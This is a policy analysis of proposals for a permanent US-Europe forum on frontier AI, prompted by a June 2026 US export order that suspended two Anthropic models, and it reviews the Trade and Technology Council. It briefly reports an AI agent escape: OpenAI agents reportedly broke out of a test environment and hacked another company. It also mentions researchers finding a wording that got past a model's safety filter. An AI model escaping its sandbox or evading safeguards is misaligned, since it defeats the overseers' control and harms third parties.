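# A Standing Transatlantic Forum on Frontier AI: How It Could Work and What It Would Have to Settle

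## Who the forum would join, and the June 2026 suspension that prompted it

A standing transatlantic forum on frontier AI would be a permanent body where the US government met European governments and regulators to deal with disputes and dangers around frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. US companies build the leading ones, and banks, ministries and cyber-defence teams in Europe use them over the internet, so a decision in Washington can change which models work in Frankfurt or London the same evening. The institutions of the European Union (EU), its 27 member states and the United Kingdom, which left the EU in 2020, hold different powers, and each would have its own claim to a seat.

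The proposal grew out of events in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models. Anthropic then switched both off for everybody. European officials had no agreed place to ask why, or for how long. *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, a paper from the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank that works on relations between the US and Europe, concluded that "a dedicated transatlantic forum is required" and predicted that without one, similar conflicts would arise with each more advanced model.

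A standing forum has fixed members, a regular calendar and named contacts, and it exists between crises as well as during them. A summit gathers heads of government for a day or two and may end in a joint statement. A treaty body, such as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, rests on an agreement that binds the states that ratified it, and such agreements usually take years to negotiate. An ad hoc call needs no setup, but the caller must first find out who is in charge on the other side, and that person has no duty to answer. Officials could create a standing forum through a non-binding arrangement, a written understanding that creates no legal duty. It would have less force than a treaty body. Its advantage over a summit or a call is that its members would already know one another, and know who decides what, when something went wrong.

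### The American agencies

A European official who wanted to discuss a frontier model with Washington in June 2026 had at least half a dozen offices to choose from. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had the strongest power. It runs export controls, the legal rules that forbid or require a licence for transfers of goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons. The bureau can send a single company a confidential letter saying that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, as the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. Lawyers dispute whether the bureau's powers cover someone abroad typing questions into an AI model, but the June letter took effect at once.

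The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to the same department. Its staff test frontier models and report their findings, and developers cooperate by agreement. CAISI cannot block or approve a release. A European testing body would find it the easiest of the American offices to talk to because their work is similar, but CAISI is also among the offices least able to make commitments.

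Other offices drew their role from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June and which sets up a voluntary government review of powerful models before release. The order assigns the design of that review to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect power grids, hospitals and other essential services (Federal Register, 2026). The NSA, the country's signals intelligence agency, does not issue export licences, but it can run classified tests and knows a good deal about what hostile intelligence services are trying to do. It could share much of that knowledge with only a few allies.

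The order also requires the three to consult other officials, including the Commerce Secretary and the National Cyber Director. The National Cyber Director, who in June was Sean Cairncross, coordinates cyber policy from the White House and advises the president. The director can get agencies to follow a common policy but does not test or license models.

The order gave Commerce only a consulting role. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, pointed out that the department nevertheless acted alone under its export powers ten days later, before the three lead agencies could have put any review in place. A forum that had invited only those agencies would have left out the department that acted.

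The list grew again on 4 October, when Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on AI. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that it would be headed by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. By the middle of the month the force had started work with a 120-day deadline and had told AI companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Trump said that it would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, but the list in *Trump names national intelligence director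 Jay Clayton* (Fortune, 2026) includes no allied governments. A European counterpart cannot yet know whether the force will become the main US contact on AI or just one of several.

### The European bodies

On the EU side, the European Commission, the bloc's executive, holds the strongest legal powers. Its AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself, order the developer to restrict or withdraw it from the EU market, and impose fines. These enforcement powers were not yet in force when the suspension came in June. They would have been of little use anyway, because the Commission cannot make an American company supply a model or make the US government allow it.

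ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has an advisory and support role and does not give orders to AI companies. It helps national teams share information about attacks and software flaws, and it prepares certification schemes. It was also the EU body expected to use Anthropic's most powerful model.

The EU treaties leave national security to the member states. National intelligence services answer to their own governments, as do cyber agencies such as Germany's BSI and France's ANSSI. National authorities also license sensitive exports, under common EU rules. The Commission therefore cannot speak for Europe on every subject that worried the US government in June. The French and German governments would expect to speak for themselves on some of them, especially intelligence.

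The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests frontier models with the developers' consent. Like CAISI, it cannot license or ban models, but it does have early access. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the institute was among those that tried to break the model's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. At least one European government therefore had first-hand knowledge of the safeguards that alarmed Washington, but nothing in the public record suggests that anyone at the Commerce Department asked for that knowledge.

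### Nineteen days in June

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group of companies and institutions an earlier model, Mythos Preview, saying that its ability to find software weaknesses made wider distribution too risky. Mythos Preview was therefore a restricted model, meaning one that only approved users may use because others could misuse it. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Project Glasswing, the invitation-only programme for defensive use, had about 200 member firms by June, including Apple, Google and Microsoft.

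On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released two successors, Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners and Fable 5 to the public. They share one underlying model but differ in their safeguards. Fable 5 has separate automated filters that block dangerous cybersecurity requests and, out of caution, many harmless ones. A person close to the company told Reuters that the US government had helped to test Fable 5 and had approved its release.

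The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time (11:21 p.m. in Brussels) on Friday 12 June, when Fable 5 had been public for three days. The letter applied only to foreigners, wherever they were, including a Canadian in Toronto or a French engineer at Anthropic's own offices. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for every customer, including Americans, but kept its older models available.

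Anthropic's technical staff met US officials online over the weekend and in person at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June. Members of Congress knew little more than the Europeans did. On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. In the letter, published in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked twelve questions, including what tests lay behind the decision, whether the department had held other companies' models to the same standard, what would count as grounds for lifting the restriction, and who in the administration could decide to restore access. They asked for answers by 26 June.

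On 26 June, fourteen days after the order, Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter. It cleared Mythos 5, but not Fable 5, for "certain trusted partners", meaning a US-approved list of organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The exemption also covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The German Marshall Fund paper dates this partial return to 30 June, but Anthropic's timeline and press reports of the letter agree on 26 June. The same day, OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, also limited its new GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the administration's request.

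Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June, after eighteen days. The German broadcaster DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that he did so after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to proactively look for security risks and address them. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after it went offline. It had an additional filter, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the filter flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming work.

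The count differs for Mythos 5, because some American organisations could use it again after two weeks. On 30 June Anthropic was still "coordinating" with the government about its other partners, including international ones. The next day the company announced that access to both models was restored, but it did not specify which foreign partners had regained access.

### Lutnick's letter and Anthropic's account of it

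The US government never published the letter of 12 June. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day that an official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent it, and Bloomberg printed the text on 16 June. Until then most of the world, presumably including European governments, knew the order only through Anthropic's description, which does not quite match the text.

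Lutnick's letter required Anthropic, until further notice, to apply for an individual licence before it exported or transferred either model to any destination, or to "any 'foreign person' wherever located". *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted by the News Times, quotes this wording. Lutnick explained how to apply and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for a breach. Anthropic described the letter as a directive to suspend all access by foreign nationals. The company had no licence that Friday evening, so the effect was the same, but a licence rule might have let a European agency gain access if anyone in Washington had been ready to discuss it. "Foreign person" is also slightly narrower than "foreign national", because it excludes foreign citizens who are lawful permanent residents of the United States. The letter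 did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, which the company chose to do for the practical reason it gave.

The larger gap concerns the reason. In the letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to the Reuters story *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Miami Herald, 2026). He did not set out the evidence or explain what such users could do with the models. The explanation most people remember, that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, comes from Anthropic. On 12 June the company wrote that this was its "understanding" and that officials had given it only verbal evidence. By 30 June it said more definitely that Amazon researchers had found a way to word requests that got past one of the filters, and that their report had reached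 the government.

Anthropic maintained that the weakness was minor, and said that its own tests had shown several less capable models, including one from a Chinese company, doing the same things. It also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and thought both extremely strong. These claims all come from Anthropic, which had a product to restore and was preparing a stock market listing at the time, and the administration published no technical findings to check them against. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quoted Lutnick as referring, when he withdrew the controls, to his bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. It was not clear which changes had persuaded officials.

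Outsiders also had reason to wonder whether security was the only motive for the suspension. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Defense Department had responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk. The Brennan Center noted both the suspicion that this dispute had played a part and the denials from allies of the administration.

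The most important question for the Europeans was why the order covered Germany and the United Kingdom if the danger was Chinese or Russian intelligence. Mayer Brown's lawyers thought that public information about the models gave some support to the worry about hostile intelligence services, but they could find no precedent for using it to justify a licence requirement on every foreign person in the world. The order may have been so broad because a web service cannot easily tell a Russian intelligence officer from a Dutch bank clerk, or because it was made in haste. Lutnick gave neither explanation, and no European government had a regular meeting at which to ask for one.

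### First reactions

The quickest organised response came from cybersecurity professionals. On Sunday 14 June, Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, and colleagues sent an open letter to Lutnick and Cairncross asking them to lift the restrictions. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported more than 40 signatures that evening. Reuters reported more than 80 by Monday, and the trade publication SC Media later counted 126 signatories, including security executives from Adobe, Zoom and the British firm Sophos.

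The signatories argued that the order hurt defenders more than attackers. They wrote that the behaviour that had alarmed officials amounted to checking code for mistakes, which programmers need to do to fix it, and that other models on the market could do it too. They called the Mythos models "quite good" at this work but "not uniquely good". They accepted that government might regulate if it relied on scientific evidence, followed a fair and open process, and restricted no more than safety required. SC Media also reported criticism of their position. Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist who himself opposed the order, accused some signatories of playing down the same abilities they had earlier presented as a threat. Zack Korman, co-founder of an AI security start-up, said most defenders had no access to Mythos anyway. His objection fits Mythos 5 better than Fable 5, which anyone could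 use until that Friday.

On the Sunday, two days after the order took effect, the European Commission was still working out what it meant for European users. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier acknowledged that the new models "raise serious cybersecurity concerns", but said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", according to Reuters' *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*.

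Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology and security, followed on Monday 15 June, writing that "Europe represents an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and calling for cooperation on powerful models. Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026) also reports her view that the episode showed the EU needed technological sovereignty and should quickly adopt measures to depend less on foreign suppliers. Cooperation and sovereignty can coexist, but they compete for money and attention, and a forum would appeal mainly to those who put cooperation first.

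Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, took a gentler line two days later at a summit of the G7 group of rich democracies in Evian, France. She told Trump, the other leaders and the heads of several AI companies over lunch that it was in both sides' interest for Europeans to use the best models safely. "We test planes before flying them," she said, suggesting that the US and the EU could lead on AI as they do on aviation safety. Payne and Brice reported for Reuters that she also praised US efforts to make AI companies act responsibly. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, hoped for "intensive co-ordination" with Washington. Europeans at the summit wanted the US to treat them as trusted partners, meaning allied countries or companies with approved access. Diplomats described the conversations to The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, as "delicate and evolving". The lunch brought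 the right people together five days after the order, but the controls on Fable 5 stayed in place for nearly two more weeks.

Lower-level contact was improvised. Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'* reported that the Commission had arranged a meeting with Anthropic in San Francisco for 18 June, with ENISA staff present. Anthropic could not lift the order itself. PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban* reported that an EU policymaker raised the ban during a trip to Washington the following week, and that Virkkunen told Bloomberg she had raised it personally with the Trump administration. The Europeans had therefore reached the administration within about a fortnight, but there is no public sign that this changed the timetable.

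ENISA's access to Mythos was still unsettled, and reports of it conflicted. The German Marshall Fund paper says the EU and Anthropic reached an agreement on access to Mythos 5 in early June, Bloomberg reported that the agency already had access to a Mythos model, and Hürriyet Daily News mentioned only talks. The best evidence is the Commission's statement of 1 July, the day Fable 5 returned to the public, because it came from the side waiting for access. The Commission confirmed that Anthropic's invitation to ENISA "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access", as quoted in MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

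## The proposals for a permanent channel

Analysts began publishing proposals in response to the suspension in July, while ENISA was still waiting for Mythos 5. A few of the ideas were older than the suspension. The proposals range from regular talks between a handful of officials about chip smuggling to a new international body that would check whether AI companies keep to common standards. A government deciding whether to join one would want to know who takes part, what it covers, what it can decide and which existing arrangement it builds on. Most of the proposals leave at least one of these questions open.

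### A small group for export disputes

The German Marshall Fund paper is clearest about what a permanent channel would discuss. It proposes a transatlantic working group on frontier AI that would deal with disputes over AI export controls before they became "another source of friction". Governments and regulators from both sides would take part, but the paper does not specify which agencies, or whether "transatlantic" includes the UK. It also does not explain what would happen if the two sides still disagreed after talking.

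The group would build on a cybersecurity mutual recognition agreement, under which each side accepts the other's test results or certificates in place of its own. It would also draw on the Trusted Tech Alliance, an industry group, and Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on AI supply chain security. The agreement looks like a weak foundation. Washington and Brussels had only promised to pursue it, in the trade deal they struck at Turnberry, Scotland, in 2025, and the UK is not a party to that deal. The people who negotiate certificates for secure products also do not issue export licences, so officials from the Bureau of Industry and Security would have to attend too.

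Calcara and Meyers (2026) expected less in *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security*, written for CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation, two months before the suspension. They judged a grand strategic agreement on AI "unfeasible" for the time being because US policy on China kept changing, EU member states disagreed about how far China was a threat, and Washington tended to see its allies as "export destinations". They called instead for regular dialogue, formal or informal, so that neither side would surprise the other. They also wanted joint scenario planning, in which officials would work through possible AI security risks, the tools for dealing with them, and the retaliation those tools might provoke.

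More concretely, Calcara and Meyers suggest a small, informal EU-US group to coordinate AI export controls. Its members would share information, watch for diverted chips and align enforcement in particular sectors. The group could not make binding decisions, but it could start without a broader agreement. In the long run, they would like a "club" of the EU, the US and other democracies such as Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, whose members would stop using export controls as bargaining tools against one another. They concede this is unrealistic in the short term.

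The work Calcara and Meyers thought most important has little to do with frontier models. Both sides have manufacturers of legacy chips, the older designs still used in cars and household appliances, and both worry that Chinese producers will flood the market and drive those manufacturers out. Calcara and Meyers reasoned that joint measures on legacy chips could help convince Washington that the EU is a useful partner on AI as well. There is some precedent for such measures, since the EU and the US drew up a common list of goods to keep from the Russian arms industry after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. But the two do not yet agree about China as they did about Russia. Even with progress on legacy chips, a Commission official would still not have known whom to call on the night of 12 June.

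Whether a regular dialogue would have helped that night depends partly on what the US government uses export controls for. Calcara and Meyers describe three conflicting purposes: denying technology to rivals, preserving an American lead, and having something to trade in negotiations. In 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, from selling its H20 chip to China, then allowed the sales, reportedly in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Officials who meet every month can clear up a technical worry about a model's safeguards, but they can do very little about a restriction that the president means to keep or trade away in talks with Beijing.

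The US would also have to want the meetings. The German Marshall Fund author argues that it should, because Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea make parts of the AI supply chain that any export regime must include. Calcara and Meyers add that more AI technology may leak to China as the US sells more of it abroad, and that allies could share the work of monitoring it.

Giambertoni's (2026) study for the research institute RAND, *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus*, approaches the question from the American side. It sets out four possible futures, which differ in whether general-purpose or specialised AI earns most of the money and in how openly developers share advanced models. In all four, the US would be likely to benefit from working with Europe to make the two sides' evaluations, tests and standards compatible, and to protect the supply of lithography machines,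 which print circuits onto chips and which the Dutch company ASML makes better than anyone else. Giambertoni also concludes that existing transatlantic bodies handle dialogue and research collaboration reasonably well, but have not produced a durable partnership with some protection from short-term politics. On this evidence, a working group would have a better chance in Washington if it began with testing than if it met mainly to hear European complaints about licences.

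### Washington's one-page offer

The US government also drafted a proposal for an AI partnership with the EU. In the week of 22 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, the ambassadors of the EU member states received a briefing on the one-page draft. *美国据称寻求与欧盟建立AI伙伴关系，聚焦监管协调与供应链安全*, a report by 李 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, relayed American press accounts that the text had three headings: regulation that favours innovation, cooperation on developing and exporting AI technology, and joint action to encourage investment.

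The passages that 李 translated match, almost phrase for phrase, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which other governments have signed and which is available from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The two are probably the same text. The signatories "support" policies that advance innovation, "plan" to cooperate on energy, minerals and chips, and "intend" to help companies invest in data centres. They will also explore ways to "jointly export our AI stack", the chips, models and software that make up a working AI system.

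None of this would have created a channel. The statement sets up no meetings, contact points or secretariat, and it does not mention export controls, restricted models or government testing.

Some member states feared that the partnership would promote American AI products, according to people who spoke anonymously about the briefing. Published US policy gave them grounds for this fear. As Calcara and Meyers point out, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 treats other countries' reliance on American technology as good for US security and calls for exports of the full American stack. The joint statement promises joint research and cross-border venture capital, from which European firms could benefit, but a country with few frontier developers has less to export under such an arrangement than the US.

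MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reported on 26 June that nearly three dozen countries had signed the AI statement, which it described as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank on technology policy, put the number at 35 by August. It is unclear whether the EU signed. The Commission signed the related Pax Silica Declaration on 25 June, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), but that document concerns supply chains and is separate from the AI statement.

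### A coalition led by Washington, or a body under the UN

According to the German Marshall Fund paper, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI went much further at the G7 lunch in Evian, jointly calling for a US-led international coalition that would set binding rules and safety standards for frontier AI. It would cover access to advanced models, controls to keep chips from adversaries, and cooperation against AI risks in cybersecurity, bioterrorism and intelligence.

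This is the widest remit proposed, and it comes from companies with a stake in the result. Rules that keep chips from China also hold back these companies' Chinese competitors, and an agreed system of access would protect them from another order like the one of 12 June. Their stake doesn't make the idea bad, but it does mean that European governments would want to know who writes the rules. If the US led the coalition and American companies supplied the models, a European member might be bound by decisions it could not block. A written promise of notice before any cut-off would be more useful to that member than a seat in the coalition.

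The G7 leaders promised far less. *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (techpartner.news, 2026) reported that their joint statement pledged closer coordination and asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. The leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give allied countries access to advanced American models.

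By September European governments had become as anxious about losing control of the models as about losing access to them, after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July and hacked another company. On 22 September the Dutch government published a joint statement by leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission. The signatories listed in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) include the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, and the prime ministers of Spain, Australia and Singapore.

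The signatories want AI companies to submit every frontier model to mandatory testing before launch, and to give qualified outside experts enough access to judge the risks. Governments would agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. The statement also asks UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and call states together when AI capabilities crossed agreed thresholds.

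As a plan for dealing with Washington, it has an obvious gap: the US did not sign. Neither did China, Japan, India, France or the UK. Without the US, the signatories have authority over the companies that build most frontier models only where those companies sell in the signatories' markets. The Commission has had that authority in the EU only since August. The absence of France and the UK is also awkward, because France is the EU's other large power and the UK has more experience of testing frontier models than any other European government. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement himself during the UK's coming presidency of the G20.

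### Talking to California and New York

The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*, published in May 2026, recommends narrower exchanges between European officials and US states that would not involve the federal government. It names the EU's AI Office on the European side and, on the US side, California's Office of Emergency Services and Department of Technology and the new AI oversight office in New York's Department of Financial Services.

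California's frontier AI law, SB-53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act is almost identical. The EU's AI Office supervises many of the same companies, so European and Californian officials could compare what a developer told each of them about the same incident, where confidentiality rules allow. The author advises Europeans to avoid the phrase "AI safety", now politically contentious in the US, and to talk about catastrophic risk, cybersecurity, children's safety or privacy instead.

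A state cannot issue or lift an export licence, though, so these exchanges would not have helped European users in June. They also carry a political risk. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order that seeks to override state AI laws and sets up a task force to challenge them in court. Many lawyers expect the order to face legal challenges, since only Congress can pre-empt state law. While that dispute lasts, the administration may well see European visits to Sacramento as support for the states.

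### What has happened since September

No government appears to have taken up the working group or the coordination group. Washington has focused on enlarging Pax Silica. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported on 12 November that the US wanted members to endorse a wider economic security pact in San Francisco on 15 November. EU countries objected to vague definitions, the terms used for superintelligence and the risk that the pact would limit their freedom to regulate.

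The Commission is also looking to other forums. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* of 24 November, Uuk (2026) summarised a Financial Times report that Brussels had so far failed to persuade Trump to back a global AI pact, but was more hopeful now that the Democrats had won both chambers of Congress. Ursula von der Leyen thought that working with Congress offered an opening but would take time. Henna Virkkunen said the EU was pursuing the matter through the G7, the G20 and the UN. None of these is a transatlantic body, and China belongs to the G20 and the UN. Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI, which three civil society groups have asked EU leaders to support.

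On 18 November, a contributor to *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) presented it to the AI Board, where member states coordinate on the EU AI Act. The experts behind the strategy wrote in a personal capacity, without money from any company, government or EU institution, and they do not all endorse every part of it. Its central aim is guaranteed access to frontier AI. Europe could get this from foreign developers or by building its own models, and the strategy concentrates on foreign access because a European frontier project would cost so much.

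That choice makes relations with Washington central to the plan, because the leading foreign developers are American. After the June order, a company can keep a guarantee only if the US government lets it. Europeans who want a firmer guarantee would have to get it from the government, and would need something to offer in return.

### Where the proposals conflict

| Proposal | Who would take part | What it would cover | What it could decide | What it would build on |
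|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working group on frontier AI (German Marshall Fund, July 2026) | US and European governments and regulators; agencies not named | Disputes over AI export controls | Meant to resolve disputes; no powers specified | Planned US-EU cybersecurity mutual recognition agreement |
| Informal coordination group (Calcara and Meyers, April 2026) | A few EU and US officials | Chip diversion, enforcement, shared information | Nothing binding | No parent agreement |
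| AI partnership (US draft, June 2026, in 李) | The US and the EU, as signatories | Regulation, supply chains, exports, investment | Nothing; it creates no body | Probably the AI statement under Pax Silica |
| US-led coalition (AI company heads, June 2026) | The US and allied governments | Model access, chip controls, cyber, biological and intelligence risks | Binding rules and safety standards | No existing body named; raised at the G7 |
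| International oversight body (21 countries and the Commission, September 2026, in Stanciuc) | UN member states | Standards, testing, incidents | Could verify compliance and convene states | Existing international mechanisms |
| Exchanges with US states (German Marshall Fund, May 2026) | AI Office; California and New York agencies | Catastrophic risk, cybersecurity, children's safety, privacy | Nothing binding | Existing agencies and state laws |
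| Expert strategy (*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe*, September 2026) | Addressed to EU and national policymakers | Guaranteed access to frontier AI, among other aims | Advice only | Independent of any institution |

The sharpest disagreement is over regulation. The 21 countries want mandatory tests before release, while the US draft favours light rules and Executive Order 14409 keeps the American review voluntary. A government could sign both texts, since the American one is vague, but it could hardly pursue both vigorously. A transatlantic forum that had to agree on mandatory testing first would probably never get to other topics.

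The size of the forum is another difficulty. The German Marshall Fund proposal rejects the existing export control regimes because they have too many members, decide by consensus and take too long to update their lists. A body built on the UN would have the same problems and more members. A small US-EU group, however, could not give countries in every region access to trustworthy evaluations of the technology, which the September signatories also asked for.

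The UK fits badly into almost all of these plans. It belongs to the G7, where the company heads made their appeal, but it would be outside a group built on a US-EU trade deal, and it did not join the September statement. If a US-EU working group had met in June, it would have lacked the British testers who already knew Fable 5's safeguards.

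## What the Trade and Technology Council and AI summits achieved

The US and the EU have already run a body much like the ones now proposed. The Trade and Technology Council (TTC), which did not include the UK, met from September 2021 to April 2024. It had fixed members and regular meetings, and it dealt with AI and export controls among many other issues.

The Trade and Technology Council was a European idea. Ursula von der Leyen and Josep Borrell, then the EU's foreign policy chief, laid the groundwork, according to *Adaptation or Atrophy*, a study by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung. They mainly wanted better trade relations after the quarrels of Trump's first term, and the Biden administration then helped to shape the plan. *Lessons from the TTC for Europe's Foreign Economic Policy* (2025), by the Paris think tank Institut Montaigne, is the fullest independent assessment and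 draws on interviews with participants. Commission officials, according to this report, designed the council to be useful whoever won the 2020 US election, but it did not survive the 2024 election.

### From working group to joint statement

Five politicians chaired the council: the US Secretary of State, the Commerce Secretary, the US Trade Representative and two executive vice-presidents of the European Commission. They met six times, first in Pittsburgh and last in Leuven, Belgium. Between meetings, ten working groups of officials carried out the council's work. The White House's *U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council Inaugural Joint Statement* (2021) set out the groups' tasks. It assigned AI mostly to the technology standards group and gave export controls a separate group. It also promised that each side would remain free to regulate as it chose.

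The AI roadmap shows how a topic moved through this process. In May 2022 the ministers announced plans for a joint roadmap on evaluating AI systems and managing their risks. On 29 November the Commission sent the member states the draft statement for the next ministerial meeting to endorse, with the roadmap attached, and officials had a roadmap text ready by 1 December. The Council of the European Union's *Revised draft EU-U.S. Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2022) marks in square brackets the passages that Washington and Brussels were still negotiating six days before the ministers met. In one of them, "[x]" had that day signed an arrangement on joint research. The ministers published the roadmap when they met on 5 December, but the two sides did not sign the research arrangement until 27 January.

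The meetings therefore worked as deadlines, but Institut Montaigne's interviewees said that frequent summits created pressure to show results, some of them cosmetic. Several member states also complained that the Commission kept them poorly informed, which it did partly to protect confidential talks.

### What it produced on AI

In its *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2022), the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council promised several things that would be useful to a forum on frontier models today. The two sides would build a public online repository of methods for measuring how trustworthy an AI system is. They would also keep a tracker of existing and emerging risks, drawing on data about real incidents, and develop tests that both could use. Three expert groups would do the work, one on terminology, one on standards and tools, and one on monitoring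 risks.

The terminology group had published 65 key AI terms by May 2023, with shared definitions and the American and European interpretations of each, according to the White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2023). A second edition, the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, added 13 terms and amended 24. Shared definitions help a regulator in Brussels and a testing body in Maryland compare reports. But the AI passage of the council's last joint statement, issued sixteen months after the roadmap, mentions neither the repository nor the tracker.

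The research arrangement also moved slowly. It covered weather and climate forecasting, emergency response, health, electricity grids and farming. More than a year after signing it, the two sides reported "substantial progress", which consisted of defining milestones for some of these subjects.

The Trade and Technology Council did not seriously address frontier models until its last ministerial meeting, in Leuven. There, the EU's AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute (since renamed CAISI) agreed to start a dialogue on benchmarks, risks and future trends, according to the White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024). Ministers never met to review the dialogue's progress.

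Nobody had promised common rules. The European Commission's *TTC Working Group 1* (2023), a one-page report on a public event about the roadmap, notes that both sides kept full autonomy and that the council "will not produce standards". Jeanmaire (2023), in *Building a Transatlantic Consensus on AI Governance*, thought the council's influence on AI was limited because nothing it agreed was binding. The export-control group had no binding powers over Washington either, which casts doubt on that explanation.

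### Export controls on Russia

Before the council existed, officials in Brussels described transatlantic cooperation on export controls as "grabbing coffee on the sidelines of a Wassenaar meeting". In the Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 countries coordinate controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. Washington had been reluctant to discuss export controls with the EU because national governments, not the Commission, license exports. The council's working group on export controls addressed this by including national officials alongside the Commission's, which none of the other nine working groups did. The member states' ambassadors in Brussels had to approve the group's decisions.

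Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, five months after the Pittsburgh meeting. The US and the EU announced coordinated export controls within days. In a commentary with Propp and Barker for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Frances Burwell attributed this speed to the working group, which "had already brought key experts together". The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Main EU and US export controls on trade with Russia* (2022) gives the same explanation. The coalition grew to 36 countries, according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Trade & Technology Council Aims at AI*.

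US and EU officials kept working together after the initial rush, telling each other which export licences they had granted and refused. By 2024 they had a platform for sharing this information. The US also widened its licence exceptions for EU countries. Export Compliance Daily's *TTC Highlights Progress on Export Licensing, US Stresses Enforcement* (2024) reported that the two sides also claimed progress in harmonising licensing decisions.

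Much of the praise comes from participants or from joint statements by governments about their own work. Russia's invasion of Ukraine would have led to coordinated export controls anyway, and countries with no seat on the council, such as the UK and Japan, joined in. The working group probably saved time, because officials in Washington already knew who handled licences in The Hague and Rome when the war began.

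Export control cooperation in the Trade and Technology Council could work without binding powers because each side already had the legal authority to restrict exports and wanted to use it against the same country. *Searching for economic security in an age of confrontation*, from the Brussels think tank European Policy Centre, calls export control the "notable exception" in a council that otherwise left out sensitive trade disputes.

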